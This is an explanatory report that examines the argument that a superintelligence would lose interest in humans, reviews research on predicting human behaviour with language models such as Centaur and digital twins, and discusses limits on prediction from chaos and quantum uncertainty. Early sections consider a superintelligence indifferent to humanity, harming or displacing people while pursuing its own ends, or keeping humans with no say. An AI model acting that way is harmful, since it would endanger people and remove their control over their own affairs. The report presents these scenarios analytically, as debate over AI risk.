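# Whether a superintelligence would lose interest in humans, and whether mutual interest could keep humans and AI coexisting

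## The argument that a superintelligence would lose interest in humans

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually every kind of thinking. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes it similarly in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, as an intelligence far beyond ours "across the board". A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because a superintelligence would also have to argue better than the best barrister and read an X-ray better than the best radiologist.

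In *Artificial, Intelligent, and Completely Uninterested in You*, the novelist Tracy Atkins (2012) complained that people discussed only friendly or hostile AI, and proposed a third possibility, an AI that does not concern itself with humanity at all. Atkins suggested that an AI's interest in human affairs might shrink as the gap in intelligence widened, so even one that began as friendly or hostile could become indifferent. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, has argued something similar in interviews since at least 2015. A 2019 remark by the entrepreneur Elon Musk suggests a similar view.

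Put as premises, the argument runs:

1. A superintelligence could predict humans well.
2. What a superintelligence can predict well holds no interest for it.
3. What holds no interest for a superintelligence, it will not protect.

It follows that a superintelligence would not protect humans. Neither Schmidhuber nor Musk states the argument in this form. This report separates the premises because the two men rely on different ones and people who accept premises 1 and 2 still disagree about what would become of humanity.

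### Prediction and interest

In premise 1, prediction means assigning probabilities to what a person or group will do. A barista who expects a regular to order a flat white nine mornings in ten is predicting him, and she predicts well if he orders one about that often. She can do this without a copy of his brain. She can also buy the right amount of milk for Saturday without knowing who will come in, since a crowd can be easier to forecast than any one of its members. Premise 1 requires accuracy but doesn't specify how much, and an AI that is right about someone nine times in ten might still find the exceptions interesting.

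"Interest" has two senses. Interest as curiosity is attention to something because there is more to learn from it. A reader halfway through a detective novel has it, and loses most of it on the last page. Interest as advantage is a stake in something because one gains from its existence or cooperation. Everyone in a building wants the boiler to keep running, though hardly any of them are curious about it. Interest of either kind is mutual when humans and AI each have it in the other.

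Premise 2 is plausible only if "interest" means curiosity. Being able to predict something may well end curiosity about it, but it doesn't reduce anyone's stake in it, and if anything people prefer their boilers and suppliers to be predictable. Premise 3 needs a wider meaning that includes any stake, since people protect plenty of things that stopped teaching them anything years ago. So the argument fails if "interest" has the narrow meaning in premise 2 and the wider one in premise 3. To repair it, a defender has to add that a superintelligence would gain nothing from humans either, which is a separate claim and needs its own support.

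Even the repaired version of the argument leaves out care. A man keeps feeding his old dog because he cares what happens to it, although it no longer surprises him and never earned its keep. The opposite of such care is indifference, which here means giving no weight to what happens to humans, good or bad. Premise 3 assumes that an AI's makers did not manage to build such care into it. If they did, the AI could lose interest in humans in both senses without being indifferent to them.

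### Schmidhuber: AIs that have understood us

Schmidhuber put the argument most bluntly in an interview with CNBC, and Teslarati's *AI machines will lose interest in humans once they surpass their intelligence* relays his remarks. He said he had talked to Musk for hours, trying to allay his fears, and had pointed out that once AIs are smarter than people, "at some point they are just going to lose interest in humans".

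Schmidhuber has given two reasons for this, one for each sense of interest. In his March 2015 Reddit answers, which appear in FastML's *Juergen Schmidhuber's answers from the Reddit AMA*, he relied on advantage. He said that people and animals take an interest in those they can compete or collaborate with, so politicians are interested in other politicians and goats in other goats. Very smart AIs would therefore attend mostly to other very smart AIs. He repeated the point in BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, where he traced it to shared goals. Two beings who want the same things can help each other or get in each other's way, and he thinks a human and a superintelligence would have too few goals in common for either.

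His other reason concerns curiosity and is much closer to premises 1 and 2. In *Godel Machines, Meta-Learning, and LSTMs*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said he expects AIs to be fascinated at first by life and by their origins in human civilisation, and to want to understand both completely. "Once they understand it, they lose interest," he said, as anybody does with something they have understood. After that, the most interesting sources of information for an AI would be others of its own kind.

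Schmidhuber is talking there about understanding, while premise 1 is about prediction. His theory of curiosity connects the two. As he summarised it on Reddit, a curious learner is rewarded for improving its predictive model of the world, so it gets no further reward from a subject it has already modelled as well as it can. But an AI could forecast elections and shopping habits accurately, and so satisfy premise 1, long before it had nothing left to learn about how human societies arose. On Schmidhuber's account, it would still be fascinated at that point. In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he said that AIs would be "super interested" in humans for as long as they did not understand life and civilisation, but he did not say how long that would be.

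Some critics have taken this early phase for the whole of Schmidhuber's view. *Taking the AI's Perspective* attributes to him the claim that AI will by default be fascinated by humanity and protective of it. The piece appears on the If Anyone Builds It site, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the danger of superintelligence, and treats the claim as a case study in how hard people find it to see from an alien point of view. In the podcast, however, Schmidhuber expects the fascination to end, and he bases his long-run reassurance on that.

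### Musk: talking to a tree

Musk made a similar forecast for a different reason. He shared a stage with Jack Ma, the co-founder of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, on 29 August 2019 (Reuters, *Tesla's Musk and Alibaba's Ma meet for the first time in Shanghai*, 2019). According to the BBC's *Elon Musk and Jack Ma disagree about AI's threat*, Musk said that human speech would sound to a computer like "very slow tonal wheezing", and that the computer would get impatient: "It'll be like talking to a tree".

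His reason was bandwidth, the amount of information a channel carries in a given time. He estimated that humans communicate at a few hundred bits per second, or a few kilobits if one is generous, and computers at a terabit (a trillion bits) per second. A person talking for an hour at one kilobit per second would convey as much as a computer could send in under four millionths of a second.

The slowness of human communication would give a superintelligence a reason to stop talking to humans, but a much weaker reason to stop studying them. Someone who talks slowly may still say surprising things, and an AI with access to libraries, cameras and medical records could learn about people without talking to them. A botanist can spend a whole career studying trees, which don't talk at all.

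Elsewhere in the same discussion, Musk said that AI would be able to "completely simulate a person in every way possible". Premise 1 needs a far weaker claim, since the barista manages without simulating anyone. Musk then moved on to the idea that people may already be living in a simulation, and in the BBC's account he drew no conclusion about boredom from AI's ability to simulate people. Later retellings have blurred what he said. Genetic Literacy Project's *Would super-intelligent AI find humans boring?* quotes the tree remark as a suggestion that AI may find humans "rather boring", but Musk's word was "impatient".

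### Whether losing interest would be dangerous

Musk and Schmidhuber both expect AI to lose interest in humans, but they draw opposite conclusions. Musk told the Shanghai audience that humanity might turn out to be a "boot loader" for digital superintelligence, the small piece of code that starts a computer and is then no longer needed. He said people would have to connect their brains to computers to avoid this. Schmidhuber told Fridman that, at least in the long run, there seemed to be "some sort of protection through lack of interest".

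They can disagree in this way because failing to protect something is different from harming it. Schmidhuber's usual example is ants. People do nothing for ants but mostly don't set out to kill them, and he says the total weight of ants is still comparable to that of humans. He can therefore grant that a superintelligence would not look after people and still deny that they would suffer for it. In another interview, according to the show notes on VoiceRank, he went further and argued that superintelligent AIs would want to protect life, though they would be more interested in one another, which amounts to rejecting premise 3.

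The conclusion that humans would die out therefore needs a fourth premise, that an AI pursuing its own ends would harm whatever it was not protecting. Schmidhuber's examples lend that premise some support. On Reddit he made an exception for the ants that invade people's homes, which people do kill. He conceded to The Hindu that humans have accidentally exterminated many species they did not know existed. He also sees no lasting way to control systems much smarter than humans, so in his picture safety depends on there being little to fight over. He expects this because most of the solar system's energy and material lies away from Earth. In 2015 he said only that one may hope for few conflicts of goals, but in December 2017, when The Hindu asked whether humans could go the way of the Neanderthals, he answered with a plain no.

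### Three grades of coexistence

Even if we knew that humans would coexist with advanced AI, we would know little about what their lives would be like. Coexistence means only that both continue to exist, which can happen in at least three ways.

The lowest grade of coexistence is bare survival, in which humans are still there but could lose their place at any time, like sparrows that nest under a station roof until a builder replaces it. In the next grade, the AI keeps humans, providing for them and deciding how they live. Kept humans may be safer than those who merely survive, but they have no say in anything. Humans live freely when they run their own affairs and can refuse what the AI proposes.

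Some of Schmidhuber's reassurances promise more than others. He told The Hindu that people are much smarter than frogs, yet there are still lots of frogs. That comparison supports bare survival at most, since frogs can't stop people from draining their ponds. If AIs emigrate into space, as he forecasts, humans would have room to live freely. Atkins imagined that an AI might either leave Earth or stay behind a wall it had built. The second outcome is less reassuring because the AI would decide where to put the wall.

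### Where the three replies strike

One reply denies premise 2, holding that a superintelligence would still find humans interesting however well it predicted them. Musk has moved to this side. Shin (2023) reported in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* that by July 2023 Musk hoped humanity could hold a superintelligence's attention, and that he thought a smarter AI would be less likely to wipe humans out.

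The reply that general intelligence is universal applies mainly to premise 1. The physicist David Deutsch holds that humans are "universal explainers", minds that can in principle create and understand any explanation. If he is right, predicting people would sometimes mean predicting ideas nobody has had yet, and the comparison with ants would be a poor guide to how a superintelligence would see humans.

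Others answer that both sides gain from coexisting. If humans were useful to an AI, it would have a reason to protect them even if it found them dull. This reply defeats premise 3 if "interest" means curiosity. If a defender of the argument broadens "interest" to include advantage, the reply applies to premise 2 instead, because a predictable partner can be valuable. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives bees and humans as an example of a partnership in which one side is vastly more powerful. Beekeepers do protect their hives, but they also keep the bees under their control.

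## How well human behaviour can be predicted today

Premise 1 of the argument is that a superintelligence could predict humans well. Nobody can test that yet, but researchers have measured how well current methods predict people, and the results depend heavily on the task. Forecasting an average over many people is easiest. Forecasting one person's next choice is harder, and forecasting how that person's life will go over several years is harder still. A fourth task is forecasting an idea before anyone has had it. A model can do well at one task and badly at another, so *BehaviorBench* (2026), a suite of tests for models of human behaviour, ranks models separately on individuals and on whole groups.

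A score also needs something to compare it with. Anyone can forecast Cairo's weather with over 90% accuracy by predicting every day that it will stay dry. In studies of people, the equivalent is to guess the most common answer every time. As an upper benchmark, researchers look at how often people give the same answer when asked again, because a forecaster can hardly be blamed for missing answers that people don't repeat themselves.

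### Averages over many people

Suppose each of a café's 400 customers has a 30% chance of buying a pastry, whatever the others do. The best guess about any one customer is "no pastry", which will be wrong 30% of the time. But the day's total will fall between 102 and 138 on about 95% of days. Differences between customers largely cancel out, so the typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of people in it. Errors that skew every prediction the same way, such as those caused by a wet morning or a mistake in the forecaster's model, don't cancel out.

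Predictions of survey answers are often scored by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for the predicted distribution to match the real one. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that its AI model scored 0.0449 on questions held back from training, meaning that between four and five answers in every hundred were misplaced. A conventional statistical model scored 0.0509, and using the national figure scored 0.0556, so the AI model improved on the simplest method by about one answer in a hundred. The held-back questions also came from families of surveys that the AI model had trained on.

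Models can do much worse on unfamiliar questions. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested "digital twins", language models that are given a particular person's earlier answers and asked to reply as that person would. People and their twins answered the same questions in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from fairness to luxury shopping. The twins' average missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, about as accurate as the average of ten real people. Adding more twins would not help much, because they share errors.

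Experiments measure a different kind of average, the effect of changing something. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, put 1,052 American adults and simulations of the same adults through five published experiments. The best-informed simulations got the relative sizes of the five effects nearly right, with a correlation of 0.92 (1 would be a perfect match), but typically exaggerated each effect almost fivefold. Five experiments are too few to show how well the correlation would hold elsewhere.

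### One person's answers

Park and colleagues also checked whether each simulation answered as its own human did. An AI interviewer had talked to each participant for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants then filled in surveys, and two weeks later they answered the questions again. In a rerun since the study's first release, the researchers gave the interviews and first survey answers to Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic. They scored it on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, withholding the person's own answer to each question.

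| Predictor | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographics alone | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| Smaller model also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Headlines about such work usually give the simulation's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency. Peng and colleagues cite 85% for the study's first version, and the figures above give 92% for the best-informed Claude simulation. But guessing the most common answer scores 75% on this measure. The Claude simulation covers about two thirds of the distance between that guess and the person's own consistency, which is a more informative figure than the 92%.

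Self-consistency is also not a strict ceiling, because a forecaster can be right about people's choices more often than those people agree with themselves. Suppose the barista's regular picks at random each morning, with a 90% chance of a flat white and a 10% chance of a cappuccino. Any two of his orders will match only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but the barista will be right 90% of the time if she always expects a flat white.

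Peng and colleagues got much weaker results for individuals. Their twins came from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of about 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions each. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) gives the accuracy of the dataset's original twins as 71.7%, or about 88% of the rate at which people matched their own answers. Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for new studies and added baselines that the original test had lacked. Their score gives partial credit for near misses, so a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answers 5 gets 83%. The twins averaged 74.8%, compared with 74.6% for a model told only demographics such as age, politics and income, 73.4% for a model told nothing about the person, and 62.9% for random answers. Twins based on over 500 answers therefore scored only 0.2 percentage points higher than the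 model told only demographics.

They also measured correlation across people, which shows whether a twin gives higher answers than other twins when its human gives higher answers than other people. On this measure the extra detail did help, but it raised the correlation only from 0.145 with demographics to 0.197 with the full record. Peng and colleagues point out that the first version of Park's study had computed correlation across questions for each person, which gives higher figures. A forecaster who knows only which answers are most common will do well across questions without being able to tell one person from another.

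One explanation for the gap between the two studies is that Park and colleagues asked about matters close to what the simulations had been given in the interviews. The answer to about one scored question in ten was in the interviews, and about four in ten more could be inferred from them. The researchers had removed questions that duplicated the interview, so the simulations were inferring answers from a life story more than copying them. Their advantage disappeared in economic games played for real money. The best-informed simulations missed people's choices by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, while predicting the group's average for everyone missed by 0.28.

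Peng and colleagues found a related sign that familiarity with an experiment affects the twins' answers. People tend to stick with a preselected option, and the twins showed this default effect strongly in a classic experiment but not in a new one. The language model's training text probably included the classic experiment, so the twins may have been reproducing published findings about people in general instead of predicting the individuals they were modelled on.

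They also argued that the twins' answers were stereotyped. On average, a twin's answers differed by 13% of the scale from those of a model that knew only the person's demographics, and by 25% from the person's own. Some of that gap would appear even if the forecasters were excellent, because two forecasters who both pick the most likely answer will agree with each other more than with a person who sometimes answers differently. When Park and colleagues repeated the test on their own simulations, those built from interviews and surveys agreed 3.6 percentage points more often with the person than with the demographic prediction. Simulations built from short self-descriptions still leaned towards the stereotype.

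Rich data do not guarantee such an improvement. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could fill in personality questionnaires as particular people would. In many set-ups the models' answers stayed close to typical scores, which kept their average error low. GPT-4 did best, but only on some traits.

### One person's next choice

The most quoted figure for individual predictability, 93%, comes from a study of where people go. In *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, Song and colleagues (2010) used three months of records showing which phone towers handled the calls of 50,000 mobile phone users. From the regularity of each person's movements, they calculated that an ideal algorithm using these records could predict the right tower up to 93% of the time. They did not build an algorithm that reached this upper bound. Location is also easy to predict, because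 people spend most of their hours in a few places. Predicting where a solicitor will be at three o'clock is different from predicting what she will advise her client, and the 93% figure covers only location.

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. The team made Centaur by giving Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model from Meta, a little extra training on Psych-101, a dataset of 160 experiments that they rewrote as plain text. The dataset covers 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices. A typical entry describes two slot machines and lists what a participant has pressed and won so far, and Centaur assigns a probability to each possible next press. The team trained it on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest.

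The score is the negative log-likelihood, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each choice a person made, averaged over all choices. Lower is better, and a model that gives each option in every two-way choice a 50% probability scores 0.69. Centaur scored 0.44, the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks 0.56, and Llama without the extra training 0.58. Centaur therefore typically gave about 64% probability to the choice that people made, and the specialised models about 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the team compared them.

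Centaur also did well on tasks that the team had altered or left out of its training. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) compares such results by the share of the available information that a model captures. For a task with *k* options, this share is (ln *k* − NLL) / ln *k*, where NLL is the model's negative log-likelihood. It is 0 for random guessing and 1 for predicting every choice correctly with certainty. On a two-option task that featured spaceships in training and magic carpets in testing, Centaur's score works out at 26%, against 12% for the specialised model. On a three-option gambling task, Centaur captured 62% and the specialised model 11%. Centaur's training had included tasks with two options and with more than three. The gambling comparison overstates Centaur's advantage, because the team had set the specialised model's parameters on a two-option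 task.

*Cross-Centaur* (2026) tries to predict a person's choices in one task from their behaviour in another, which is closer to knowing the person. Its model beat Centaur in every setting, but by small margins. Where it improved most, the typical probability assigned to the choice a person made rose from about 45% to 49%.

### What Centaur's critics found

Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, traced much of Centaur's advantage to patterns in people's earlier choices, such as a habit of repeating or alternating. When they removed the psychological task entirely, Centaur still beat the specialised models. When they removed the history of choices, it did worse than those models on some other tasks.

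In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J. Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices, and it beat the specialised models on all four tasks. When given only the sequence of choices, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not really understand instructions and relies on statistical cues in the data. Its scores did fall, however, when they removed the correct instructions.

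Their test is stronger evidence against Centaur's understanding than against its forecasts. The people it was predicting had never seen the order to press J, and their earlier choices would often have contradicted it, so a sensible forecaster would have ignored the order too. Someone's habit of alternating is also a real fact about that person, and using it to forecast their choices is still prediction. Relying on earlier choices becomes a handicap in a new situation, where there are none to extrapolate from.

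The Centaur team's analysis supports part of the criticism. For two experiments, the team estimated a noise ceiling, the best score to expect given how much people's answers vary when they are asked the same question again. Centaur far exceeded the ceiling, which was possible because the standard calculation ignores patterns from one choice to the next. When the team made Centaur predict each answer separately, it only matched the specialised models and reached about half the ceiling.

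Other critics have asked whether Centaur behaves like a person when it isn't being corrected. In the main test, Centaur is given the participant's actual responses before each new prediction, so its mistakes can't build up. Binz and colleagues also ran it through whole sessions on its own, and in three tasks its results resembled people's. In one gambling task, it averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8. Namazova and colleagues (2025), assessing Centaur as a substitute for human participants, found that it predicts next choices well but that the behaviour it generates differs from people's. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found its short-term memory and reaction times considerably different from a human's. They argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that Centaur was never severely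 tested, and that successful prediction would not explain the mind in any case, though Premise 1 depends only on prediction.

Live Science asked Centaur's developers about the criticism but had no answer by the time it published. Their original paper does address one worry, because they looked for signs that Llama had already memorised the experiments before the extra training and found none. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) describes a larger dataset that Binz and others have since assembled, Psych-201, with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants.

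Researchers have also started to set harder tests. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* tests its models on 18 experiments from Psych-201 that were absent from their training. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) holds back whole studies, so that a model isn't trained on some participants in an experiment and tested on the others. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), which used Centaur's simulations to look for theories that also hold for humans, says that distance from the training data is likely to matter and recommends returning to real participants when that distance is large.

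### One person's life course

The best-known test of prediction over years gave much poorer results than tests on choices between slot machines, which take seconds. Salganik and colleagues (2020) ran it as a contest called the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. The contest used data from a study that had followed several thousand American children from birth. The organisers gave research teams thousands of variables on 4,242 families, collected up to the child's ninth year, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

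The organisers scored the entries by R² on families whose outcomes they had withheld. Predicting the average for everyone gives an R² of 0, and perfect prediction gives 1. The best of the 160 teams scored about 0.2 for school grades and for material hardship (being unable to afford basics such as food or rent), and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple statistical model did almost as well using four variables that a sociologist could easily have chosen.

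Different methods also tended to fail on the same families. That suggests a shared obstacle, but the contest couldn't show what it was. The data might have lacked important information, such as whether a neighbour helped with homework. A few thousand families may have been too few for the teams' methods to learn from, and some of what happened between ages nine and fifteen may have been luck. Researchers can't use self-consistency to tell which explanation is right, because a child can't repeat those six years. The contest also predates today's language models, so it provides little evidence of how well they would do with the same records.

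### A person's new ideas

None of these studies tests whether a model can predict an idea that is new to everyone. Their participants press a key, pick an answer or divide money, choosing from options the researchers listed beforehand. Peng and colleagues did ask people and twins to produce ideas in one study, but they compared only how creative other people found the ideas, so a twin could match its human's rating with a completely different idea.

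A real test would require the forecaster to write the idea down before the person had it. This would be awkward to score, because a forecaster who succeeded would have had the idea first. Self-consistency can't serve as a baseline, since a person can have an idea for the first time only once. Deutsch's argument about universal explainers concerns this task, so the scores on the other three are not evidence for or against it.

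### What a more capable predictor might gain

Every score above comes from particular data and a particular model, so it sets a minimum for how well behaviour can be predicted. A superintelligence could do better wherever people behave consistently and today's models miss the pattern. For example, when Park's participants repeated the economic games two weeks later, their choices correlated at 0.90 with their earlier ones, while the simulations built from interviews and surveys reached between 0.45 and 0.50. Most of what the simulations missed was therefore stable, and a better predictor could in principle have found it.

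Predictions may be weak partly because of the language models used to make them. Companies train these models further to make them useful assistants, which makes them less like people, according to *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. In Park's games and in several of Peng's studies, the simulated people were also too rational or too well informed. A system built to forecast people rather than to help them might avoid both faults.

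Better data would also improve predictions, although more of the same kind may not. When Park and colleagues deleted 80% of each interview, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Adding survey answers to the full interview raised it to 72.8%. An AI with access to someone's messages, purchases and medical records would have kinds of information that none of these researchers used.

It is much harder to say how far prediction could improve. Park's participants changed about one answer in five within two weeks. Some may have misread a question or answered carelessly, and others may have changed their minds after an argument at home. A predictor that knew about the argument might have foreseen the change, so inconsistency on a retest does not prove that people behave randomly. But a retest cannot separate unmeasured causes from real chance, and neither can a low score for predicting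 a single life. These experiments were also not designed to test whether limits such as chaos would stop even a superintelligence.

Fairly simple methods can already forecast what a crowd will buy, and a superintelligence would presumably do it better. But if premise 1 of the argument about lost interest means knowing what a particular person will do over the next ten years, or what ideas they will have that nobody has had before, today's results give it very little support.

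## Limits on prediction that greater intelligence may not remove

Better data and a more capable model might improve today's weak predictions of individuals, but some obstacles may remain however capable the model is. Small errors can quickly grow large enough to ruin a forecast, the necessary measurements may be physically impossible, some processes may have to be simulated step by step, and people can change their plans when they hear a forecast. Whether these obstacles limit premise 1 depends on how brains and societies work, and the evidence on that is uneven.

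### Chaos

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that nothing would be uncertain to an intelligence that knew the position of everything in nature and every force acting on it. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, reply that such an intelligence would need perfect measurements, and that in a chaotic system a forecast based on anything less soon becomes worthless.

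A system is chaotic when small errors about its present state grow exponentially. An error that starts at size ε and grows at rate λ reaches size ε × e^(λ*t*) after time *t*. The forecast stays useful until the error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate. Setting the two equal and solving for time gives the forecast's horizon:

*T* = (1/λ) ln(tolerance / initial error)

Better measurement shrinks the initial error, but the forecast horizon depends on the logarithm of that error, so even a huge gain in precision adds little time. Suppose the error doubles every second, which makes λ about 0.69 per second, and starts at a thousandth of what the forecaster can tolerate. Her horizon is about ten seconds. Instruments a million times more precise would add only about 20 seconds, because 20 doublings multiply the error by about a million. To see an hour ahead, she would have to start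 with an error smaller than her tolerance by a factor with over a thousand digits, while the width of the observable universe divided by the width of an atom is a number with fewer than 40.

Heninger (2023) uses the example of pinball, where uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the table's disks, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom has become as large as a disk. A superintelligence could calculate faster than people, but to predict the ball's position beyond that point, it would still need to know where the ball started to within less than an atom's width.

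Brains are partly chaotic. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), a review by the research group that published Heninger and Johnson's essay, describes connected neurons from guinea pigs in which prediction errors double every 5 to 10 milliseconds. Measuring those cells a million times more precisely would extend a forecast by only 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. During an epileptic seizure, errors in predicting the whole brain's electrical activity double every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, so the same improvement would add 6 to 10 seconds. In healthy rabbits, the neurons that process smell fire chaotically until a familiar smell arrives, then settle into a regular pattern. RIKEN's *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024) describes a computational analysis by two neuroscientists that suggests chaos could help brains calculate probabilities.

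None of these cases involves an ordinary human decision. Researchers disagree about whether the normal activity of a whole human brain is chaotic, because some kinds of noise produce scalp electrode readings similar to those from chaos. Chaos in single cells also may not affect behaviour. If the firing of many neurons averages out what happens inside each of them, a predictor could ignore the molecules and work with the firing patterns. AI Impacts thinks it likely that uncertainty does grow all the way up from the atomic scale in at least some parts of the brain, some of the time, but concedes that this is hard to show.

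People also correct many small errors as they go. A commuter who misses her turning goes round the block and still reaches the office by nine, so a forecast of where she will be at ten can be right even if it got her route wrong. A predictor that keeps watching her can also restart its forecast from new measurements, as weather forecasters do every day.

Even where chaos rules out an exact forecast, a predictor can often get the statistics right. Heninger and Johnson accept this for simple chaotic systems, but they note that in some systems the statistics themselves drift unpredictably, and that others can settle into several quite different patterns depending on tiny differences at the start. AI Impacts reports that chaos in humans is often of these two kinds.

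### What nobody can measure

Prediction here means assigning probabilities, so chaos makes forecasts less certain but not necessarily wrong. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) gives the example of a supercomputer that forecasts a 23% chance of a thunderstorm in Shanghai on a particular date next year. An extra butterfly might change whether the storm happens, but it would hardly change the 23%, because the computer had already averaged over many possible histories. Aaronson therefore looked for a reason beyond chaos why even a perfect forecaster could not work out the right probabilities.

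He calls this Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. For example, a lender might put a borrower's chance of defaulting between 10% and 30% and have no basis for narrowing the range. Ordinary quantum randomness isn't Knightian, because physicists who know a system's quantum state can calculate the exact probability of any measurement result. But they may not know the state, and quantum mechanics limits what they can find out about it.

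The limit comes from the no-cloning theorem, which rules out any machine that copies an arbitrary unknown quantum state. The simplest such state belongs to a qubit, the quantum version of a bit, which can be in a combination α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ of the two ordinary values. Suppose a machine correctly copies |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩. Because quantum mechanics is linear, the machine must turn the combination into α|00⟩ + β|11⟩. Two true copies would instead be (α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩), which expands to α²|00⟩ + αβ|01⟩ + αβ|10⟩ + β²|11⟩. The results match only if α or β is zero, which means the qubit was just an ordinary bit. Measuring the qubit doesn't help either, because it yields a single bit of information and generally destroys the original state.

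That matters for predicting people only if several further things are true:

- Some quantum states that reach the brain must go back to the early universe without passing through any ordinary object that a predictor could have measured instead. Aaronson calls qubits of this kind "freebits".
- The brain must amplify them. For example, a single photon might shift a few molecules near one of a neuron's sodium channels, so that the neuron fires when it otherwise would not have, and the person eventually decides differently.
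- The photon must not have other large effects, or a predictor could measure those and leave the brain alone.
- Whatever determines the person's choices must include detail too fine to measure without disturbing it. If neurons and synapses work like the components of a digital computer, with the quantum level beneath them as mere noise, a predictor could copy the neurons and synapses and forget about the rest.

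Nobody has established any of these. Aaronson suggests that radiation left over from the Big Bang might carry freebits, but he raises two problems with the idea. The radiation was emitted about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, and the hot gas that emitted it may have been the kind of intermediate object a predictor could have measured. He also asks whether somebody deep in a mine, shielded from the radiation, would become predictable. He describes himself as sceptical of the whole picture and defends it only as coherent and open to refutation by future neuroscience.

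The objection Aaronson takes most seriously involves an AI that breaks ties between equally good options by consulting the movements of a gerbil in a box across the room. If the gerbil is unpredictable in the Knightian sense, so is the AI, but it would be absurd to think that the gerbil had made the AI free. Aaronson replies that an engineer could unplug the gerbil and leave the AI's program intact, whereas in a brain the source of unpredictability may be impossible to separate from the thinking. His reply concerns freedom, not prediction. The gerbil would still make the AI unpredictable, but only in how it breaks ties, and an observer could still learn which options the AI considered equally good.

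Eleven years later, in *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, a written version of a talk, Aaronson suggested that being impossible to copy gives humans a special standing. Anyone can restore a deleted AI from a backup or make it write a different poem, whereas a person, if the conditions above hold, gets only one chance. He proposed teaching AIs to look for creative, intelligent beings that nobody can copy, and not to destroy or enslave them.

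One commenter, Ben Standeven, objected that the proposal would have AIs value bacteria and quantum computers as highly as people. Its wording excludes bacteria, which are neither creative nor intelligent, but it might well cover an AI built on noisy hardware that nobody could copy. Getting AIs to adopt the value at all is a bigger difficulty. Aaronson concedes that human specialness would not protect people from an AI that doesn't care about it.

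### Processes without a shortcut

Astronomers can calculate the date of an eclipse centuries ahead without tracking the Moon through every orbit in between. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its outcome is to run every step.

John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that are either live or dead. At each step, a live cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. A small pattern called a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so we can calculate without running the game that it will move 250,000 cells in a million steps. For many other patterns, nobody knows a better way to predict the outcome than running the game. If human lives resemble those patterns, a superintelligence could not predict how a life would turn out without simulating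 it step by step.

A superintelligence could still predict another agent by simulating its computation step by step. Aaronson makes this reply using the time hierarchy theorem, a result from the theory of computation. No program can simulate every *n*²-step program in significantly fewer than *n*² steps, but a simulator exists that needs only about *n*^2.0001. For *n* equal to one million, that is about 0.14% more than a trillion steps, ignoring fixed overheads. So one agent can predict another if it has slightly more computing power, and a superintelligence would presumably have far more.

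To be useful for prediction, a simulation of someone's brain would also have to run faster than the brain itself. One that ran a thousand times faster would cover the next 24 hours in under a minute and a half, leaving plenty of time to act on the result. It would still need an accurate starting state and everything the person was going to encounter that day, including phone calls, which brings back the problems of chaos and measurement. Irreducibility means that prediction takes a lot of computation, especially for billions of people at once, but it doesn't by itself make prediction impossible.

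Many questions about an irreducible process can still be answered with little computation. Anyone can estimate when a kettle will boil, even though there is no shortcut for calculating the path of each molecule. Similarly, the commute of a person who has taken the same train to work for eleven years may be easy to predict, even if their exact thoughts are not.

### Forecasts that change what people do

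Unlike a pinball, a person can hear a forecast and decide to act against it. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because publishing one could make it false.

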